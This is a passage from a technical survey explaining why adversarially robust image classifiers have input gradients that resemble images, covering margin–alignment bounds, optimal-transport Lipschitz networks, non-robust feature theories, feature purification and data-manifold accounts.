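For example, take a network with one hidden unit, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and the logit $2h + 3$. For the image $(3, 4)$, the hidden unit is 6 and the logit is 15. The gradient is $(2, 2)$, so the linear part is $2 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 14$. The biases $-1$ and $3$ contribute the remaining $-1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 1$. The same split holds for networks with convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, if the stored means of the normalisation layers are counted as biases.

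Without biases, the gap between the two logits is exactly $x \cdot g^\dagger$, and the linearised margin equals the binarised alignment. With biases, writing $\beta^\dagger = \beta_i - \beta_k$, Etmann and colleagues proved that

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\| \left\| \frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

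where $g$ is the logit gradient of the predicted class. The middle term on the right is the cost of using one logit's gradient instead of the gradient of the gap.

If the extra terms are small, a large margin implies a large alignment, but a large alignment doesn't imply a large margin. With weights $(3, 4)$ and a bias of $-20$, the image $(3, 4)$ has an alignment of 5 and an output of 5, but a margin of only 1. The inequality has nevertheless inspired attempts to train for alignment, and *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) drew on it for a defence against adversarial examples. Etmann and colleagues suggested penalising the part of the gradient that is not parallel to the image. They warned that this penalty would also shrink the gradient, and that a smaller gradient alone makes a network more robust.

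### Margins and alignment in trained networks

Etmann and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of a gradient penalty to get networks that differed mainly in robustness. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with $\lambda$ from 10 to 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with values from $10^4$ to $10^7$. They estimated each network's margins on 1,000 validation images with three $L_2$ attacks: a search along the loss gradient, PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the closest adversarial example.

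Median alignment rose with median margin on both ImageNet and MNIST, regardless of the attack used. The increase seemed more than proportional on ImageNet, but on MNIST alignment levelled off among the most robust networks.

They also compared the two quantities image by image. On MNIST, images with larger linearised margins had higher alignment, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the networks. The linear approximation does not explain the lack of correlation, because the linearised margin closely tracked the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on both datasets. So more robust ImageNet networks have higher alignment overall, but within a single network, images further from the decision boundary do not tend to have higher alignment.

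Etmann and colleagues gave a statistical reason why median alignment can rise anyway. On ImageNet, the inner product of image and gradient was positive about as often as negative, so for about half the images the gradient correlated negatively with the image. Alignment ignores the sign, so its median measures how widely the inner products spread around zero, and that spread grew with robustness.

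The resemblance was also faint. In the plots from Etmann and colleagues' conference talk, median alignment on ImageNet rises to roughly 400, evidently for pixel values from 0 to 255. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at 130 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 33,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. If a photograph's length as a vector is of the same order, an alignment of 400 means a cosine of little more than 0.01 between gradient and image, or an angle of about 89 degrees. That is several times the cosine a random direction would give in so many dimensions, but far below the 1 that a copy of the image would give. Alignment probably misses most of what people see in these gradients. A line drawing, for example, can be recognisable and still have almost no pixel-by-pixel correlation with the photograph, because it leaves out the broad areas of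 light and dark.

To explain the difference between the datasets, Etmann and colleagues measured how much of the logit gap came from its linear part, $x \cdot g^\dagger$. On ImageNet, the median size of this part rose from about 40% of the median gap to almost 100% as the penalty grew. The networks became more like the linear example, so alignment increased both because the margin grew and because alignment became more closely linked to the margin. On MNIST, the linear part made up nearly the whole gap until the median linearised margin reached about 2.4, and then its share fell abruptly to below half. Alignment levelled off at about the same point, because larger margins still raised alignment but the growing bias part weakened the link between them, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

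Etmann and colleagues conjectured that any accurate ImageNet classifier has to be very non-linear, and that the penalty makes it less non-linear. This would explain a weak correlation in the less robust networks, but it fits the most robust ones less well. If the bias part were small at each image, the linearised margin and the binarised alignment would nearly coincide, yet they report that their observations also hold for the binarised alignment. A ratio of medians can be close to 1 while the bias part remains large at many individual images, so the conjecture only partly explains the missing correlation.

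### Biases, shifts and the origin

Even with two pixels, the margin can grow without the gradient resembling the image any more closely. If the classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has a bias of 10, its output and margin at $x = (3, 4)$ are both 13, far more than the length of the image, but the alignment is still 3. With a bias of 100, the margin would be 103 and the gradient would be the same. In practice, the bias can't grow indefinitely, because the classifier also has to label the other class correctly. But that limit depends on where the other images lie, not on how closely the gradient resembles $x$.

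Etmann and colleagues knew of this problem and offered a second bound that absorbs the bias by moving the image along the gradient. In this example, alignment is measured at $(13, 4)$, where it is 13. The equation then holds, but for a different image from the one people compare with the gradient.

A related problem is that changing how the images are encoded can change the alignment without changing the margin. Suppose the weights are $(1, 0)$ with no bias, so that $x = (3, 4)$ has margin 3 and alignment 3. If we subtract 3 from the first pixel of every image and raise the bias to 3, every label and margin stays the same, but the image becomes $(0, 4)$ and its alignment falls to 0. Adding 10 to the first pixel instead, with a bias of $-10$, gives an alignment of 13.

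Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the same to a real network. They shifted the pixel values of MNIST digits from the range 0 to 1 to the range $-1$ to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. This left the predictions and gradients unchanged but altered the maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. Another shift made a chequered pattern appear in these maps. The numerator of $\alpha$ is the sum of such a map, up to its sign, so alignment has the same weakness. Etmann and colleagues acknowledged that alignment depends on shifts and normalisation. One could fix a convention, for example by subtracting the average image first, but the alignment would still depend on which convention was chosen, even though the gradient looks the same to a person under all of them.

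A more recent version of the theory limits the bias. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) approximate a network near each training image by an affine function whose bias is at most a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the length of the weights. For a single output, the margin is then at most $\|x\| + \lambda$, and it reaches this value when the weights are parallel to the image. With $\lambda = 10$, the best margin for $(3, 4)$ is 15, compared with 13 for the weights $(1, 0)$. Walker and colleagues argue that ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights and biases, keeps the bias bounded in this way. They also prove that, under a joint limit on the size of the gradients and biases, the classifier with the lowest training loss has logit gradients that are all multiples of the training image.

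The second theorem applies to data they call sparse, where a network can change its loss on each training image without affecting the others. Their experiments suggest that many image datasets are only partly sparse. When they trained on a subset of MNIST, alignment fell as they increased data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). When they robustly trained networks on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, alignment rose with network size. The theory also predicts a gradient that copies the entire photograph, including the background, whereas the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted stand out at the object's edges.

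Resemblance to the image explains only part of the phenomenon. If the gradient were an exact copy of the image, following it would change only the contrast. Following a robust classifier's gradients can turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, so the gradients must contain something that is not in the starting image.

### Gradients that point from one class to another

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, trained a kind of classifier whose gradient does have a reason to contain the other class. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than the distance moved:

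$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|x - x'\|$$

If $f(x) = 2$, no perturbation shorter than 2 can bring the output to zero and change the label. The output, which includes any bias, is thus a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. To enforce the condition, they normalise each layer's weights so that the layer can't stretch distances, and replace ReLU units with units that sort their inputs.

A function that is zero everywhere is also 1-Lipschitz, so the training loss has to push the outputs of the two classes apart. Serrurier and colleagues took theirs from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one heap of earth into the shape of another with the least total effort. The heaps here are the distributions of the two classes, $P_+$ and $P_-$, and a transport plan $\pi$ pairs images of one class with images of the other. The smallest average distance between paired images equals the largest gap in average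 output that a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \pi} \|x - x'\| \;=\; \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_-}[f(x)]$$

Maximising the gap alone produces a poor classifier. On two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem, the outputs for the two classes overlapped although the classes were easy to separate. Serrurier and colleagues therefore added a hinge term, which penalises any example whose output is not on the correct side of zero by at least a chosen amount. They proved that the resulting problem is still a transport problem, but it gives extra weight to pairs that are close together.

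In a later paper, *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) worked out what this implies for the gradient of $f$. Suppose the transport plan pairs the cat $x = (3, 4)$ with the dog $x' = (3, -2)$, at a distance of 6. At the optimum, $f$ falls by exactly 6 between them. It can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so it has to fall at that rate along the whole line, and the gradient at the cat is $(0, 1)$. In general,

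$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{x - x'}{\|x - x'\|}$$

for an $x$ in the positive class. If $f(x) = 2$, then moving 2 units against the gradient leads to $(3, 2)$, where the output is zero. Nothing closer can be on the boundary, so this is also where the nearest adversarial example lies. Another 4 units lead to the dog. The result about the boundary requires that there be a gap between the two classes.

In theory, treating the gradient as a difference between images from the two classes repairs all the defects of the margin argument. The output measures the margin whatever the bias, and shifting every image leaves the difference unchanged. Because the gradient is this difference, following it leads to the other class. But the gradient now resembles the image only to the extent that the difference does, so the original claim is lost.

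The first paper compared several networks trained to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities' faces. Serrurier and colleagues altered images until they just crossed each network's decision boundary. The changes were barely visible for an adversarially trained network, and more visible but hard to interpret for 1-Lipschitz networks trained with other losses. They made sense only for the network trained with the transport loss, where they added structure around the eyes and the top of the nose or erased the glasses. The loss therefore seems to matter as well as the Lipschitz constraint. But the transport network was also the hardest to attack. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with an $L_2$ budget of 5, it classified 56% of images correctly, against 13% for the adversarially trained network and about 30% for the others. Changing its output therefore took larger perturbations, which are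 easier to see.

The second paper used the same method to open mouths and add moustaches and hats. To do this, Serrurier and colleagues moved the image 5 to 20 times as far as the formula requires to reach the boundary. On ImageNet, where their networks were 67 to 70% accurate, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the method did not produce significant changes of class. They suggested that transport is hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes. Maximising a class's output did produce recognisable goldfish and butterflies. But adversarially trained networks can be used to change an ImageNet photograph into another class, and the theory is weakest for these most striking examples of the effect.

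The ImageNet gradients nevertheless agreed well with human judgements of which parts of a picture matter. Serrurier and colleagues compared gradient maps with a large collection of such judgements, using a rank correlation scaled by how well people agree with one another. Their two transport networks scored 0.54 and 0.57. A ResNet-50 trained specifically to match people scored 0.44, while a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one both scored 0.33. The adversarially trained network's accuracy of 74.8% suggests that its training perturbations were small, so its low score is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. This comparison is one of the few direct tests of whether a gradient marks the regions people consider important, rather than whether following it makes a convincing picture.

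It is uncertain how closely a trained network approaches the theoretical optimum. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, point out that the transport gradient may not be defined for a finite set of points, such as a training set. They built pairs of continuous image distributions for which they knew the correct gradient, and tested networks trained by methods from the GAN literature. Three methods recovered the gradient's direction with a cosine above 0.9. Others did worse, and one gave a gradient almost orthogonal to the correct one. Networks like Serrurier's did about as well as one of the three best methods on artificial data with 2 to 128 dimensions, but Korotin and colleagues did not test them on images. A trained network can therefore approximate the transport direction, at least between distributions constructed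 for the purpose.

Even the exact transport direction may not be what makes robust gradients look meaningful. Optimal transport pairs images by their distance in pixel space, and the straight line from a cat image to the dog image paired with it is a cross-fade between the two pictures. Gaziv and colleagues used similar blends, though of images not paired by optimal transport, as their controls, and these did not change people's answers. PGD training and Gaussian noise also don't minimise a transport cost, so the theorem does not apply to the networks in which Tsipras, Kaur and their colleagues found the effect.

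## The view that robust training discards features people cannot see

Another explanation applies to PGD training, gradient penalties and randomized smoothing. Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that people would not notice the changes. A network whose loss stays low under all such changes has to ignore them too, so it can't rely on any pattern that one of them could erase. They argued that the network must then rely on patterns closer to the ones people use, which makes its gradient recognisable.

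### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues worked this out for artificial data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

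An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean of their average from 0.03 to $-0.03$ and reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

More data or a cleverer classifier would not help. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have had under the opposite label, so anything a classifier gains from them on ordinary data counts against it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with standard accuracy $1 - \delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

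$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can thus be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary data and under attack. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of each label, is not robust here.

Adversarial training drops the weak features of a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ because an attack can subtract more from the score than those features add. As in the four-pixel example, the attacker lowers the score of the correct label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A weak feature with weight $w_i$ adds $0.03\,w_i$ to that score on average, but the attack subtracts $0.06\,w_i$. The strong feature adds $0.9\,w_1$, and the attack subtracts only $0.06\,w_1$. The gradient of the score is $w$. Scaled to length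 1, it is $(0, 0.01, 0.01, \dots)$ for the averaging classifier, with 10,000 faint values, and $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ after adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the weak weights go to exactly zero in a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the few best-correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. In this simple case, choosing the features was enough to make a classifier robust.

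### Predictive patterns in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain weak features of this kind too. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

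$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. The training set looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

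The perturbed images might have contained a little visible evidence of the new class. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore replaced each class with one fixed alternative, so that the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

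Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set that contains only robust features. For each image, they changed a randomly chosen photograph until it produced the same response in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer as a second photograph, then gave it the second photograph's label. Standard training on these images produced a partly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network classified 42.2% of test images correctly under an $L_\infty$ attack of 3 brightness levels, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. Under an attack of 8 levels, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

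If these patterns are real, a standard network's gradient may accurately show what the network uses, and it looks like noise because people can't recognise the patterns.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues proved a result about gradients for a simple case with two Gaussian classes. The classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. Standard training here means estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, which gives a linear classifier. The gradient of the difference between its two logits points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This direction gives more weight to features with little spread, because even a small difference between the classes is informative in those features.

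Robust training maximises the likelihood under the worst perturbations. It learns the same centres, but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number that falls as the $L_2$ budget grows. With no budget, $\lambda$ is infinite and $\Sigma_r = \Sigma$. As the budget grows, the robust classifier treats every direction as more spread out than it is, and the relative increase is largest where there was least spread.

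The narrow ridge used earlier to illustrate the score, with standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, gives a two-dimensional example when the centres are at $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$. The two coordinates are equally informative, but a much smaller perturbation can cancel the vertical one.

| $\lambda$ | $L_2$ budget | Learned variances | Gradient direction | Angle to the line joining the centres |
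|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 1.00 and 0.01 | (1, 10) | 79° |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.02 and 0.03 | (1, 3.9) | 70° |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.19 and 0.14 | (1, 0.87) | 35° |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.62 and 1.11 | (1, 0.24) | 8° |

The gradient turns towards the line joining the centres, and accuracy on unperturbed points falls from 92% in the first row to 86% in the third. The budget here limits the root-mean-square length of the perturbations, a simplification that Ilyas and colleagues made for the proof. They proved the formula only for budgets below a limit that depends on the data, and the budgets in the lower rows may exceed it. They also proved that the largest angle between the gradient and this line, over all choices of centres, is smaller for the robust classifier than for the standard one. The centres in the example produce the largest angle possible for the standard classifier.

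The near-perfect alignment in the last row needs perturbations of 1.13, while each centre is only 1.005 from the midpoint between them, so an attacker could move a typical point into the other class. The result also doesn't fully explain the pictures of robust gradients. The line joining the centres corresponds to the average dog minus the average cat, which would be a blur for real photographs. Like any linear classifier's gradient, it also can't trace the object in a particular image.

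### Purifying the weights of each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied a network whose gradient does change from image to image. They assumed that each image is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are orthogonal patterns. The entries of the vector $z$ are the amounts of each pattern in the image, and only about $k$ of the $d$ entries are nonzero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of those entries, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

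Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training gives many of the hidden neurons weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The first term is one pure pattern. The second, which they call a dense mixture, is a small amount of each of the other patterns. It builds up because each step of gradient descent adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, weighted by $w^\star$, always correlates with it. The mixture hardly affects the output on any ordinary image, so training on ordinary images doesn't remove it.

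Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each image contains 28 of them, about the proportion in Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem. With 9,999 coefficients of about 0.0028 each, the mixture has length of about $0.0028 \times 100 = 0.28$. An image of length 1 shares only 28 patterns with the mixture, and their positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so its inner product with the mixture is about 0.003. A perturbation of length 0.01 spread over all 10,000 patterns gives the same inner product.

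The input gradient of this network's output is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons active for the image. If one neuron is active for each of the 28 patterns, the pure parts are at right angles and add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$. The mixtures all point the same way, so they add up to a length of $28 \times 0.28 \approx 7.8$. The gradient is then mostly mixture, although each neuron is nearly pure. Without the mixtures, the gradient would be a sum of only the patterns present in this image. That would explain how a robust gradient can trace an object, which neither of the two linear models can do.

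Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training removes the effect of the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly. The network becomes robust to every perturbation of the same size as the training attacks, even if each attack is a single gradient step. Standard training leaves the network vulnerable even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with much of this. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, two common image networks, the weights after standard training were close to the weights after further adversarial training, but correlated little with the initial random weights. The adversarial training raised ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%. However, the weights stayed close partly because they stopped this training once robustness reached its target, to avoid the further drift that might have occurred in the weights of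 individual neurons.

They also synthesised images by following the gradient of a single hidden neuron for 2,000 steps, and got meaningful pictures only from robust networks. In a third test, they rebuilt adversarial perturbations as sums of a robust network's learned patterns. Perturbations computed on a standard network needed many more of these patterns than those computed on a robust one, as one would expect if standard networks contain dense mixtures.

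The theory doesn't explain why robust training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In it, the purified network is almost perfectly accurate both with and without an attack. But Allen-Zhu and Li's own ResNet-34 classified 93.9% of unperturbed images correctly after standard training, and only 64 to 82% after adversarial training from random weights, depending on the attack. The model of Tsipras and colleagues does predict a drop of this kind, because the features that robust training discards in that model are useful.

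### Are the discarded features real?

Some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations adversarial bugs. They relabelled images perturbed this way and trained a new network on them. The network classified 11.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random and 7.8% when they were fixed, about as well as guessing.

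To measure how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. They measured how much each successful attack on the original network changed the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks caused less than a tenth of that difference at an $L_\infty$ budget of 3 brightness levels, compared with 0.2% at 8 levels. Bugs therefore matter mainly at small budgets, and at the usual budget of 8 levels, nearly all successful attacks change something that independently trained networks also respond to.

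Non-robust features may be useful only in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that non-robust features help with supervised classification but not with other kinds of learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unperturbed test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features misleading the standard networks. A feature can correlate with the label across a dataset and still mislead on some of its images.

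Robust and non-robust features also probably cannot be neatly separated. Crawford and colleagues took the network they had trained on supposedly robust images and used it to build another training set in the same way. The new images looked like those built with a standard network, which suggests that non-robust features had come back. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. If so, "discarding features" is too simple a description, and robust training may work more like the purification in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory.

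People can also sometimes see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses tests in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

### Regularisation as a rival explanation

One can also explain the gradients without hidden features. Adversarial training and gradient penalties are both forms of regularisation, which means they favour simpler or smoother functions. A smoother network changes its output less under small perturbations, and its gradient varies less erratically from pixel to pixel. On this reading, smoothness produces both the robustness and the readable gradients, and accuracy falls because the network is too smooth to fit the data well.

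The two-feature model can't show whether the attack or a penalty on large weights removed the weak features. An attack lowers the score of the model's linear classifier by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is close to a standard penalty of this kind.

The relabelled images are harder to explain by regularisation alone, because smoothness doesn't explain why perturbations computed on one network should teach another to recognise ordinary photographs. The kind of regularisation also seems to matter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, penalising large weights doesn't make the network robust. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much. It made bugs rarer but left the features as fragile as before. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ perturbation needed to manipulate the features was 0.38 for both this network and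 a standard one, and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one.

Crawford and colleagues tested robustness but did not compare input gradients. Their results suggest that not every way of smoothing a network is enough to make it robust. A method that limits sensitivity to the input, such as a gradient penalty, is a regulariser. It also reduces the network's reliance on patterns that small perturbations can erase, so for such methods the two explanations describe the same process.

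### What invariance leaves unexplained

The argument from human perception uses a norm ball, meaning all changes up to a given size, as a crude stand-in for the changes people ignore. If a black-and-white edge running the full height of a CIFAR-10 image moves sideways by one pixel, 96 colour values change by their whole range. That is an $L_2$ change of 9.8, about 31 times the budget Tsipras and colleagues used in training, yet people would hardly notice it. Conversely, some changes within the common $L_\infty$ budget alter what people see, as with the house that observers labelled as a road. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that the right set of perturbations depends on the application, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list alternatives, including distances based on perception and distances along the data manifold.

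Even with a better set of perturbations, the argument would not establish that a classifier that ignores what people ignore also uses what people use. In the two-feature model, the robust classifier's gradient has a single non-zero entry, so drawn as an image it would be one bright pixel on a blank background. If every photograph of a dog carried the same strong pattern of random dots, a robust classifier could rely on the dots, and its gradient would show them. The definition of a robust feature does not refer to objects or people. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which examines how networks pack many features into few neurons, uses artificial data in which the robust features are simply those with a high amplitude.

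Purification also does not guarantee features that people can see. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem for $L_2$ perturbations holds for any dictionary of orthogonal patterns, including patterns that look like static. With such a dictionary, the purified gradient would also look like static. The gradient shows an object only if the patterns that identify a class and are strong enough to survive the perturbations are outlines and parts of objects. This is plausible for photographs, but it depends on the images and does not follow from robustness alone.

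## The view that robust classifiers ignore changes that lead away from natural images

If a classifier's output hardly changes when an image moves off the data manifold, the set of plausible images, then its gradient has to lie mostly along the manifold, in directions that turn one plausible image into another. People can recognise such changes, whereas a step off the manifold adds what looks like static. Bordt and colleagues proposed that gradients look more meaningful the closer they lie to the manifold's tangent space, and Srinivas and colleagues argued that robust training brings them closer to it.

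### Weights that training never corrects

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) showed why a standard network might react strongly to changes off the manifold. It studied the simplest kind of manifold, a flat subspace. Suppose every image has three pixels and the third is always 0. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, which is 0 for the third pixel, so the weights on that pixel keep their random starting values. The network may classify every such image correctly, but an attacker can still change its output by raising the third pixel.

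Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and a single output, whose sign gives the label. They drew the first-layer weights at random with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, and fixed the second-layer weights at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose the data leave $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused, and $k$ hidden units are active for an image. Then the part of the output's gradient that lies in the unused dimensions almost certainly has a length of at least

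$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those dimensions and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48, regardless of how long the network trained or how accurate it became.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a step in one fixed direction in the unused dimensions can flip the label of any image in the subspace, with the length of the step depending on the image. The proof needs far more unused dimensions than hidden units. With 2,856 unused dimensions, it covers networks of at most eight hidden units. Their experiments with deeper networks showed similar behaviour.

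Smaller starting weights leave a smaller residue. Weight decay also shrinks the residue, because it multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step and nothing in the data pushes the unused weights back up. If the factor is 0.9999, less than 1% of the residue is left after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks on it. Starting with smaller first-layer weights made the networks harder to attack, both off the subspace and without any restriction, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace.

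Photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem. Image networks also remain easy to attack even though researchers routinely train them with weight decay. Leftover starting weights are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

Measurements by Bordt and colleagues suggest the same. As a network learned their artificial digits, they tracked the fraction of the logit gradient's length that lay in the tangent space. The fraction began at the level of a random vector, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. A fixed residue alone can't explain the fall. They also proved that high accuracy doesn't prevent the problem. They constructed a task on which a classifier makes no errors and has the largest possible margin, yet its gradient is orthogonal to the tangent space for almost half the images.

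Adversarial training with an $L_2$ budget avoided the later fall. At the end of training, the average fraction was 0.68 for the robust network and 0.31 for the standard one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. The robust network's fraction was also higher on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of medical images. These results agree with Beomsu Kim and colleagues' earlier suggestion that adversarial training confines loss gradients to the manifold.

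Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare pictures without telling them about gradients or manifolds. In one task, each pair showed the tangent and orthogonal parts of the same map of an artificial digit. Participants judged the tangent part more structured in 580 of 600 trials and never chose the orthogonal part. When they compared two whole maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent fraction by 315 to 143.

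On CIFAR-10, participants judged that gradients multiplied by the image highlighted the object better than plain gradients, by 217 to 36. The multiplied maps also had a larger tangent fraction (0.43 against 0.27), but this comparison is less convincing because multiplying by the image puts a copy of the image into the map. The digit results do support the link between the tangent space and visible structure. However, a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, and it is unrelated to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore regard alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

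### Two descriptions of the same property

Srinivas and colleagues gave exact definitions of robustness off the manifold and of gradients that lie along it. Let $f$ be one output of a classifier, such as the probability of a class, and let $x$ be a point on the manifold. The matrix $P$ projects any vector onto the tangent space at $x$, so random noise $u$ has an off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}} = u - Pu$. The classifier has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho_1$ if

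$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1$$

The ratio compares the output's response to the off-manifold part of the noise with its response to all of the noise. The definition for gradients has the same form:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f - P\,\nabla_x f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

This is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches zero. A small step $u$ changes the output by $\nabla_x f \cdot u$. Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, so the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f\|^2$. With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, so $\sigma^2$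 cancels in the ratio.

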